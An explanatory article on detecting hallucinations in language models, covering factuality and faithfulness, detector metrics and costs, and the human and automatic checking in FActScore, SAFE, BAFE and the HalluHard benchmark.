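# Costs and limits of checking language models for hallucinations with outside sources, human raters or trained classifiers

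## What a hallucination check needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one of the likelier ones. Unless it is connected to a search engine or a database, it does this without checking any outside source, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call a model's fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's evidence does not support it. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older language programs often wrote plain nonsense, which readers spotted easily, whereas the errors of current models look much like the sound text around them.

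Detection means finding hallucinated statements after the model has written them. Because the wording offers few clues, a checker needs something to compare each statement with. This can be a reference work, a specialist's judgement, a collection of past errors or further output from the same model, but each is expensive or unavailable in some situations. Much research therefore goes into detectors that need neither reference works nor collections of past errors. The drawbacks of these detectors are less obvious than their advantages and depend mainly on the type of error they are meant to find.

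### Factuality and faithfulness

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) distinguished factuality from faithfulness, and later surveys have adopted the distinction. A statement is factual if it agrees with the world or with a trusted body of knowledge. In their example of a factuality error, a user asks about Thomas Edison's contributions to technology, and the model answers that Edison developed the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. A statement is faithful if it agrees with a document that the model received. In their example of a faithfulness error, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model writes that the river rises in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". A checker has to find out who developed the telephone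 to catch the Edison error, but needs only the paragraph to catch the Nile error.

A statement can be faithful to its source but false, since an accurate summary repeats the source's mistakes. A faithfulness check can also flag a true statement because the source doesn't contain it. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text does not give that date, so the check would flag it whether or not it is right.

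Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Huang and colleagues also count ignoring an instruction or making an algebra error as a failure of faithfulness. An older pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, separates statements that contradict a source from statements that the source cannot confirm. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between these schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. The narrow sense of faithfulness, agreement with a supplied document, is the useful one for detection because it specifies which text to check the output against.

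### What a checker can compare an answer with

Outside evidence is text other than the model's own output, such as Wikipedia, web pages or the supplied document. A system that uses it usually begins by splitting the answer into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each. It then retrieves passages that seem relevant to each claim, and a second model, the judge, decides whether they support it. This requires a source that covers the claim, a search that finds the right passage and a judge that interprets the passage correctly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) identifies obscure subjects, recent events and copyright-restricted material as weak spots. If the passages are thin or outdated, the system may miss a false claim or flag a true one. The judge also makes errors, and may accept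 a false claim if it lacks the relevant knowledge or shares the biases of the model under test. FActScore uses Wikipedia as its outside evidence, and HalluHard uses web search.

Human judgement takes a competent person's time, written instructions and usually outside evidence, because few raters know the answer offhand. Raters also have to agree on what they are labelling, where a label marks whether a given span, claim or answer is hallucinated. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of human-annotated answers. Asked what Petra van Staveren had won a gold medal for, the model replied that "Petra van Stoveren" had won a silver medal at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing. One rater might mark the misspelt surname. Another might mark "silver", or the year and place, since she won her gold in Los Angeles in 1984. A strict rater could mark the whole reply,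 because the question asked for her event (the 100-metre breaststroke) and the reply never mentions it. These raters would all understand that the answer is bad, but they would label it differently.

Trained detectors also need labels. They are classifiers fitted to examples of hallucinated and sound text, so somebody has to assemble labelled examples before the detector can check its first answer. People can write the labels, as they did for the RAGTruth collection, or a stronger model can, or a programmer can replace some of the words in correct sentences with false ones. The finished classifier doesn't need outside sources. However, it learned what errors look like from its training examples, and Alansari and Luqman warn that a detector trained on one task, or on artificial errors, may not work on other tasks or kinds of error. Some trained detectors, known as probes, read a model's internal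 activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, instead of its text. A probe therefore needs access to the model's internals as well as labels.

A zero-resource detector relies on the model itself, without outside evidence or examples labelled for hallucination. The idea is that a model will give much the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT draws several answers to the same prompt and compares them, while semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. Other zero-resource detectors look at the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. These methods require only the ability to draw more samples or access to the model's internal numbers.

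Agreement among a model's answers shows that the model is consistent, but it is only indirect evidence that the answers are true. A model that has absorbed a falsehood may repeat it every time, and a detector that compares answers with one another can't distinguish such a self-consistent error from knowledge. Alansari and Luqman add that token probabilities also fail when the model is confident and wrong, so combining the two signals may not make a check more robust. Much of the case for or against zero-resource detection depends on how often models make such errors, which is an empirical question.

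### Black-box and white-box access

The checks a user can run depend partly on how much of the model the user can see. With black-box access, the user sends a prompt and reads the text that comes back. White-box access also reaches the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the activations and the ability to train the model further as part of it. They place grey-box access between the two, as a partial view of the internals that may include only log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to inspecting every component.

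Customers of a commercial model can usually check only its output. Bestetti and colleagues observe that people reach GPT, Claude and Gemini mainly through an interface that shows no internals, and they suspect that this explains why 34 of the 50 detection studies in their review work from text alone. The other 16, in which they include studies that use token probabilities, apply only to models with open weights, such as LLaMA and Mistral. Access to token probabilities has also narrowed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log-probabilities, and Microsoft's documentation lists the same restriction for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Companies have a motive to withhold log-probabilities, because an analyst can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note in their work on outside safety evaluators.

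According to the changelog entry, customers also cannot set a custom temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. They can still ask Astra the same question ten times, but they cannot increase the variation between the answers. A consistency check may miss hallucinations when its samples are too similar.

When a model is closed, its text can still be checked with other models whose internals are visible. Creo and colleagues did this with small models that each specialize in one language. Their method flags words that are much less probable under the model closest to the subject than under the rest, on the theory that a Spanish model will give an error about Spanish kings a lower probability than a Finnish model will. They tested it on answers from 38 language models in 14 languages, and scored it by dividing the amount of text that both the detector and the human raters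 marked by the amount that either marked. The result was around 0.3 in most languages, roughly what one gets by marking every word as hallucinated, while other systems reached about 0.6 on similar measures. The word scores did correlate weakly with the raters' marks, which marking every word cannot achieve. The method needs no training data, but Creo and colleagues tuned its three adjustable settings, including the threshold for a flag, on about 50 labelled English answers. A zero-resource detector can compute its scores without labels, but choosing a threshold or measuring the detector's error rate will generally require a few.

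### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of hallucinations that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound statements that it flags. A user looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is precision, the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common errors are in the text as well as on the detector.

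Take a detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 statements of which 20% are wrong. It flags 140 of the 200 wrong statements and 80 of the 800 sound ones. That makes 220 flags, of which about 64% are right. Now give the same detector 1,000 statements from a better model, with only 5% wrong. It flags 35 of the 50 wrong statements and 95 of the 950 sound ones, and about 27% of its 130 flags are right. The detector has not changed at all. In general, with p for the share of wrong statements, R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

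precision = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

For this detector, false alarms outnumber correct flags once fewer than one statement in eight is wrong. To bring precision back to 64% when 5% of statements are wrong, with recall unchanged, its designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 2%. Alansari and Luqman report that many detectors based on token probabilities flag too much and are especially imprecise when hallucinations are rare. A detector with fixed error rates therefore becomes more annoying to use as models improve, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

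Most detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and flag statements that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold raises both recall and false positives. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen sound statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUC compares one statement from each group, it doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so a detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. If the detector in the calculation above gives only a yes or no, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.80 at both error rates, even though its precision falls from 64% to 27%.

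Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which statements are wrong, and that knowledge normally comes from human labels. Rater agreement measures how consistently people label the same material when they work independently. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but it overstates their reliability when errors are rare. Two raters who each marked 5% of statements as wrong at random would agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the statement. Measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for complete agreement, correct for this. Low agreement makes every score based on the labels less certain, and Creo and colleagues say this applies to their own results.

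### The cost of checking

The expenses fall into two groups. Fixed cost covers what one pays once, such as the labelling of examples and the training of a classifier. Cost per check covers what one pays again each time, whether for search queries, a judge model, extra samples or a specialist's minutes. Hence:

total cost = fixed cost + number of checks × cost per check

A trained detector tends to have a high fixed cost and a low cost per check. Most of the cost of human raters and web search recurs. A detector that compares ten fresh samples costs little to set up, but the model must write ten more answers for every check. If a trained detector costs A to build and c per check, and a search-based system costs nothing to build and d per check, with d larger than c, the trained detector becomes cheaper after A / (d − c) checks. The number of checks can therefore determine which system to use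 before anyone has compared error rates. That number depends on the unit being checked, because a system that verifies atomic claims one by one needs thirty checks for an answer with thirty claims.

Someone also has to review the flags. In the calculation above, a reviewer reads about 1.6 flags for each real error found when 20% of statements are wrong, and about 3.7 when 5% are. The cost per check should include this time, which is easy to overlook when the detector itself costs almost nothing to run. The formula has no term for the errors the detector misses, which number 60 per 1,000 statements in the first case and 15 in the second. The harm from a missed error depends entirely on who acts on it.

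## Human raters and Wikipedia in the FActScore study

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check each claim in model-written biographies against Wikipedia. They published the price of the work and how often two raters agreed, then built an automatic checker to replace the raters. Researchers still test new checkers on the study's labels, so its faults carry over into later work.

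### The definition

FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports. If an answer splits into n claims,

score of an answer = (number of claims the source supports) / n

A model's FActScore is the average of this over all the prompts that it answers, leaving out refusals.

For example, according to one sentence, the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows. The sentence splits into eight claims. Raters found support in Wikipedia for four of them, including that she had appeared in *ASAP*, but not for the two claims that she had appeared in the other shows. The last two claims were that those other shows are television shows. The raters marked both as irrelevant, since this doesn't matter if she was never in them. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%.

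Irrelevant claims therefore count against the model, as the published totals show. PerplexityAI, a system connected to a search engine, often copied search results that had little to do with the person. It scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without its irrelevant claims.

The definition rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
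- The source does not contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Biographies consist largely of specific facts, such as dates and jobs, and Wikipedia covers a great many people.

Omissions do not lower the score. In one example, a short biography of Mary I of England accurately describes her parents and her exclusion from the succession, but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. A model can also raise its score by writing less or by refusing to answer about obscure people. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer with the score.

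### What the raters did and what it cost

Min and colleagues chose 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They sorted candidates into 20 groups, by five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and drew evenly from the groups. They then prompted InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI with "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name, and removed the refusals.

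InstructGPT first split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the results, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A different group, freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, then checked the claims. They listed fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour test. In each task they saw up to three biographies of the same person, one from each model, beside a window for browsing Wikipedia. They marked every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They also picked out the Wikipedia sentence that backed each supported claim and rewrote any biography sentence that contained an error.

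Raters were told to search all of Wikipedia and not to use other sources or their own knowledge. "Not supported" therefore covers claims Wikipedia contradicts as well as claims it never mentions. On these labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and their work cost $4 per biography. Biographies averaged 26.3 claims for InstructGPT, 34.7 for ChatGPT and 40.8 for PerplexityAI, so each claim cost about 15, 12 and 10 cents, respectively. A task took about 25 minutes and contained roughly 100 claims if all three models had answered, so a rater spent about 15 seconds on each claim. Raters could work this fast because the claims in a biography overlap, and a rater who has read the person's Wikipedia page can settle many at once.

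Checking costs far more when the evidence comes from outside one encyclopedia. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues hired a professional annotation company to check 1,952 claims from models' answers about misleading stories on Japanese social media. Three people judged each claim separately, and each read the question, the whole answer and up to ten web pages from approved sites. A judgement took three minutes on average and cost $2.50, around 20 times as much as in the 2023 study, so each claim cost $7.50. At that price, a biography of 34 claims would cost about $85 with one rater and $255 with three. Part of the difference is pay, since the company's charge works out at about $50 per hour, but most of it is the time each judgement took. Even then, 29% of the claims in the finished dataset were labelled "not enough information", nearly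 always because the pages found did not settle the question.

### Disagreements and mistakes

Min and colleagues gave a tenth of the tasks to two raters, who agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Given the published shares of the three labels, these rates correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Raters agreed least about PerplexityAI, the most accurate system, whose errors were subtler.

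Min and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed 21% of them to rater mistakes. About 70% involved questions with no clear answer. For example, the title of Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer includes the word "inventor", but according to the text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one, so it is debatable whether the page supports calling him an inventor. Similarly, Chadwick Boseman produced a single music video, and raters could differ on whether that made him a producer. These cases violate the assumption that support for a claim is beyond dispute, and they occur even in biographies, which the study used because they are comparatively factual.

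The FActScore study rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that raters had labeled "not supported", and the reasons for the label varied. For 13 of the claims, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted each one. For another seven, a page did not mention a film role or a donation to charity that it would probably have mentioned if the claim were true. Five were opinions, mostly praise that PerplexityAI had copied from a critic quoted in Wikipedia and presented as fact. One was irrelevant and should have been labeled that way. For another, Wikipedia was inconsistent, with a table listing one award for a film and the text mentioning several. The remaining three, or 10%, were raters' errors.

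The raters typically made errors because they missed supporting text on pages other than the person's own. One rater rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*; the article on the newspaper supports the claim, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention it. PerplexityAI had few rejected claims, so if a tenth of them were in fact supported, its score would rise by only about one point. One false alarm in ten matters more to someone using the labels to find individual errors. The sample included only rejected claims, so it cannot be used to estimate how many unsupported claims the raters accepted.

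### Human raters on harder material

Biographies are easier to check than much of what people now ask models to write. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested raters on harder text and got worse results.

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed questions in fields where they had published, and checked the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid test claims among the others that they already knew to be right or wrong. The final test set had 143 of these, including 120 sentences that the researchers had altered to make them wrong. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

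A rater who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the altered sentences. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones to score so low. This is a poor result for people working in their own fields, though the test may exaggerate the problem because fewer claims are wrong in ordinary use. Among the test claims that nobody had altered, 27% were unsupported.

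The same specialists did much better as reviewers, when their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In three further rounds, they saw an AI checker's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the existing label, and decided whether the verdict or the label was better argued. They switched from a wrong verdict to the checker's correct one in 22.4% of cases, and from a correct verdict to its wrong one in only 2.8%. The finished collection of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. Nearly two thirds of the specialists' time on the test claims went into the first round, in which they worked without help.

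People miss errors even when they check a text against a supplied document and don't have to search for anything. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from an older collection of human explanations of errors in summaries. The researchers could use only 25% of the explanations unchanged, and found that many errors were missing. They judged the work too hard for crowdworkers and did it themselves, with a language model suggesting further errors for them to accept or reject. Two of them marked the same 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

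Crowdworkers can do considerably worse. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 passages marked by crowdworkers who had been screened with a qualification task. The reviewers judged 45.3% of the marks to be correct. Others were partly right or in the wrong category. Only one reviewer looked at each, so this figure also rests on unchecked human judgement. Fatigue may explain some of these failures. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an AI annotator with access to tools matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue affect people, and cites earlier evidence that an answer's assertive tone changes how many errors they notice.

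### The automatic estimator

Human checking costs $4 per biography, so few developers would use it on every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator that automates the same steps. InstructGPT splits the biography into claims, and a second model classifies each one as true or false. For the second model, Min and colleagues tried ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's open LLaMA model, and several ways of using them.

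In the simplest version, the judge is given only the claim and the question "True or False?", and answers from memory. The retrieval version first searches the person's Wikipedia page for the five passages most relevant to the claim and places them before the question. A third method, which uses no judge, hides each word of the claim in turn, uses another model to calculate from Wikipedia text how likely the hidden word is, and accepts the claim if the average likelihood is above a threshold. The combined version accepts a claim only if both the judge with retrieval and this word test accept it.

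Min and colleagues compared the estimates with the raters' labels in two ways. The first was the error on the average, the gap in percentage points between the estimated and the human FActScore. The second was the F1 score, which measures how well a checker identifies individual unsupported claims. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect checker scores 100.

| Judge and method | InstructGPT: error / F1 | ChatGPT: error / F1 | PerplexityAI: error / F1 |
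|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, from memory | 7.1 / 61.2 | 7.8 / 52.2 | 34.7 / 31.4 |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and word test | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 39.6 / 40.0 | 31.7 / 25.4 | 3.3 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval and word test | 5.2 / 86.6 | 4.7 / 77.8 | 8.7 / 60.8 |

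Min and colleagues say their estimator has an error of less than 2%. The best method for each of the three models achieves this, but no single method does so for all three. Estimates from LLaMA with retrieval and the word test are very close for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but off by almost 10 points for PerplexityAI. Finding out which method suited which model required human labels. For a new model without labels, Min and colleagues advise running the two best methods and reporting how well they correlate.

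Retrieval improved the verdicts on single claims in every case. It also did better than a check based on SelfCheckGPT, in which the LLaMA judge compared each claim with fresh biographies from the model that made the claim. That check reached an F1 of 66.0 for InstructGPT and 48.4 for ChatGPT, while the same judge with Wikipedia passages reached 78.7 and 61.9. Min and colleagues note that SelfCheckGPT's developers had found a much smaller gap, and suggest that this was because the developers had tested it on better-known people.

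### A good average from wrong verdicts

The smallest error in the table, 0.1 points for PerplexityAI, belongs to a checker with an F1 of only 51.1. A checker would get about that F1 if half its flags were right and it found half of the unsupported claims. Its average was nearly perfect because its mistakes cancelled out:

estimated score − true score = (unsupported claims accepted − supported claims rejected) / n

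Suppose a set of biographies contains 100 claims, of which 70 are supported. A checker accepts 12 of the 30 unsupported claims and rejects 12 of the supported ones. Its score of 70% is correct, but 24 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. It misses 40% of the unsupported claims, and 40% of the claims it rejects are supported.

Cancelling errors also explain why the method that judged single claims more accurately could give a worse average. ChatGPT with retrieval made fewer mistakes on single claims than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were too high. The combined LLaMA method made more mistakes, but they were split more evenly between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. A low error on the average is enough for ranking models, but a reader who wants to know which sentence of a biography is wrong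 needs reliable verdicts on single claims, and no method gave these for PerplexityAI.

In a sample of 30 mistakes by ChatGPT with retrieval, 70% occurred because the search returned five passages with no direct evidence. Establishing that an actor was not in a certain film, for instance, may require reading a whole page. In another 17%, ChatGPT answered correctly when given only the correct passage, but the other passages led it to the wrong verdict. A model can also disregard the passages it is given. LLaMA accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, both with and without passages from his page. The word test rejected the claim because one passage calls him Canadian.

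Even so, the estimator let Min and colleagues score 6,500 biographies of 500 further people, written by 12 language models and by humans. Human raters would have cost $26,000, at $4 per biography. (The paper's conclusion gives $65,000, which does not match its own price.) GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the open models of the time, and larger versions of the same model scored above smaller ones. The human-written biographies scored highest, but they came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, so they were bound to do well when checked against Wikipedia.

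Zhao, Liu and colleagues later found that the estimator cost 2.1 cents and took 40 seconds per answer (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025). At that rate, checking the 6,500 biographies would cost about $137, less than a hundredth of the price of human raters.

The original estimator depends on closed commercial models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) works with models anyone can download, using Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to judge them. Gemma's estimates differed from the human scores by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Olmo did well at splitting but was off by as much as 24.6 points as a judge. For ten of the models from 2023, the new scores correlated with the old ones at more than 0.99.

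GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with the original ChatGPT judge, 59.9% with the original LLaMA method and 50.1% with the open version. A shift that affects all models alike does not change the correlation between two estimators, so the correlation can be nearly perfect even when the scores differ by 23 points. FActScores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the estimator.

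### Where Wikipedia falls short

Min and colleagues tested how often gaps in Wikipedia make a true claim look like an error. They took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and looked for them on the whole web. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good, but with a sample of 30, the real share of unsupported claims that are true could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The study also included only people with Wikipedia pages, and a checker of this kind has nothing to search when a person has no page.

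Zhao and colleagues found a larger problem with the automatic version. They had three people check 786 claims from biographies, using anything on the internet. The raters agreed fairly well (a three-rater kappa of 0.77), but the FActScore estimator matched their majority verdict only 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to how little of Wikipedia the estimator searches. The raters in the 2023 FActScore study could use all of Wikipedia, but the estimator searches only the page of the biography's subject. For example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* when it appeared in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because Hackford is named on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

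Wikipedia also contradicts itself more often than the definition of FActScore allows for. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and used an AI system to search for conflicting statements. They confirmed 23 conflicts by hand, or 3.3%, and regard this as a minimum because the system may have missed some. They also assembled a larger collection of conflicts from important articles. More than half were about numbers, and many of these were off by one, often in a date. Biographies contain many such details. In 2023, for example, FActScore raters disagreed over whether Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009, and Wikipedia gives both years.

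The estimator used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, so claims about later events would count as unsupported until someone updated the copy. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for instance with a company's policy or a regulator's decision, so they attached a date to every label. Without the date, a later user can't tell whether a checker has made a mistake or the facts have changed.

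The assumption that all claims matter equally is also harder to defend outside biographies. In the answers that Niwa and colleagues collected, only a quarter of the claims addressed the question directly, and the rest were mostly background. A plain average gives a wrong statement about whether an ambulance is free the same weight as an error in a side remark. All six language models they tested as checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the claims that answered the question than on the background, a difference hidden by an average over all claims.

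The evidence for specialist subjects is thinner. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarize ten research papers on language processing and ran the estimator with an archive of such papers as its source. They call this test, in which the estimator gave a score of 73.6% and human checking gave 66.2%, a proof of concept. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes FActScore's way of extracting claims as specific to biographies and inapplicable elsewhere. *MedScore* (2025) introduced its own way of extracting claims from medical answers, and found that the choice of verification method greatly changed the score. Progress is slow partly because human labels are expensive. *TriQua* (2026), a newer checker, was still evaluated mainly on the 2023 biographies, since few other collections have human labels for individual claims.

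Most successors to FActScore look for evidence on the web. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each claim to make sense by itself and then runs five Google searches for it by default. VeriScore, also from 2024, discards unverifiable statements, such as opinions and advice, before searching the web. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE agreed with the human raters 84% of the time. Each answer cost 49 cents to check, more than 20 times as much as with the FActScore estimator, and took nearly half an hour. Zhao and colleagues' own system consults Wikipedia first and runs one web search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support. It agreed with the raters 89% of the time and cost about 7 cents per answer. These results are again for biographies. On the research reports in the DeepFact study, SAFE judged 56% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 53%. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that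 the evidence for a technical claim is often spread over a whole document, so short search excerpts seldom contain it.

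## Web search as the judge in the HalluHard benchmark

Wikipedia suits biographies, but it covers much less of what lawyers, doctors and researchers ask language models about, such as exceptions to rules of evidence, details of clinical guidelines or the methods of rarely cited papers. Even for biographies, the FActScore estimator rejected true claims because the supporting sentence was on a page it never opened. Later checkers therefore searched the open web, which covers far more but takes longer and costs more to search.

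The test questions also had to become harder because, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD*, recent models make few errors on the older benchmarks. SimpleQA is a collection of short questions with one indisputable answer each. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of them correctly, and about 3% of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% even without web search. Fan and colleagues wrote questions about less familiar material and built a judge that opens the sources a model cites.

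### SAFE and its search snippets

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out with LongFact, and Fan and colleagues designed their judge as an improvement on it. SAFE first rewrites each atomic claim so that it can be checked on its own, for example by naming the film in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". It then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results. The model uses those results to write the next query, and after five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

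Serper returns only snippets, the short extracts shown under each link in search results, not full pages. A model might correctly state the highest dose that a guideline allows for patients with kidney disease, when the guideline gives this dose only in a table on page 40. The search may find the guideline, but the snippet is likely to come from its introduction. SAFE could then mark the true claim as unsupported because the snippet doesn't include the table. Further queries won't help if they return the same introduction. Fan and colleagues mention tables, figures and footnotes as places that snippets tend to miss. They add that snippets can also cause the opposite error, when an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm a false claim.

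Searching five times per claim is also slow. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when its steps ran one after another. Their own checker, BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation), took 7.17 minutes and cost $0.067. It searches the web once for each claim that Wikipedia does not support. BAFE agreed with the human raters on 89.31% of the 786 claims and SAFE on 84.48%, a difference of about 38 claims.

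Zhao and colleagues left a relevance check out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers, and earlier research had found that SAFE's check removed relevant claims. They give two reasons why one search did better than five. A Wikipedia page gives the judge continuous text, while snippets often lack context. SAFE's repeated searches also returned many duplicates, and the extra text could distract the judge.

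The agreement figures show less about how well BAFE handles false claims than about how well it handles true ones. BAFE estimates that between 90.5% and 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies are correct, depending on length. If the 786 claims were similar, a checker that accepted everything would agree with people about as often as BAFE does. BAFE also accepts a claim if either Wikipedia or the search results seem to support it, which corrects many wrong rejections but gives a false claim two chances to pass.

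BAFE still saves money and time. Zhao and colleagues built it to study how the length of an answer affects its accuracy, and their main experiment required 1,615 answers. At the average rates above, checking them one at a time would have cost about $800 and taken 32 days of continuous running with SAFE, compared with $108 and eight days with BAFE. Longer answers cost more to check, and the study found that they are also less accurate. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500.

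### Questions that require citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from an existing collection for testing legal research tools, and a language model wrote another 50 from past California bar exams.
- **Research (250).** A model wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000.
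- **Medicine (250).** These come from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023.
- **Coding (200).** These ask for programs or software libraries in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

After the model under test answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Each conversation therefore contains three answers. Every question ends with an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

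The instruction solves a problem with the definition of hallucination. Fan and colleagues call a statement hallucinated if neither the knowledge a model took from its training data nor the documents in the conversation support it. Outsiders generally cannot search a commercial model's training data, and checking Wikipedia isn't enough because the model may have learned the statement elsewhere. A citation gives the judge a specific source to look up. If the source exists and supports the claim, they treat the claim as grounded, and if nobody can find the source, they treat the reference as invented.

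HalluHard measures whether a model's claims are faithful to the source it selected, not whether they are true, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

### How the HalluHard judge works

The judge is a chain of programs and language models. First, a model extracts atomic claims from the answer, each with its citation. Under its instructions for legal answers, it must skip any case that the answer lists without describing. It must also skip expressions of uncertainty, and it may not guess which source in a closing list belongs to which sentence. These rules keep the later steps manageable, but a false statement without a citation never gets checked. The method would therefore miss much of an ordinary answer, because models often cite nothing.

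A planning model then writes a search query for the claim and receives five candidate sources from Serper. In each round, it can also choose sources to open in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF. If it judges the evidence insufficient, it revises the query and searches again, for at most five rounds. SAFE, by contrast, runs all its searches even when the first has found enough evidence.

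The judge downloads these documents, extracts their text and cuts it into blocks. It chooses among the blocks with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The judge then reads the blocks most relevant to the claim, up to a limit of roughly 1,500 words. It can therefore draw on any part of a paper, but it reads only a small part of a long one. If the embedding model picks the wrong blocks, the judge lacks the evidence it needs, as SAFE does when it gets a bad snippet. Selecting the wrong text also caused most of the sampled errors of the FActScore estimator.

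In the final step, GPT-5-mini-thinking compares the claim with the selected text and judges whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If the model cannot decide, the claim goes to another language model that can search the web by itself.

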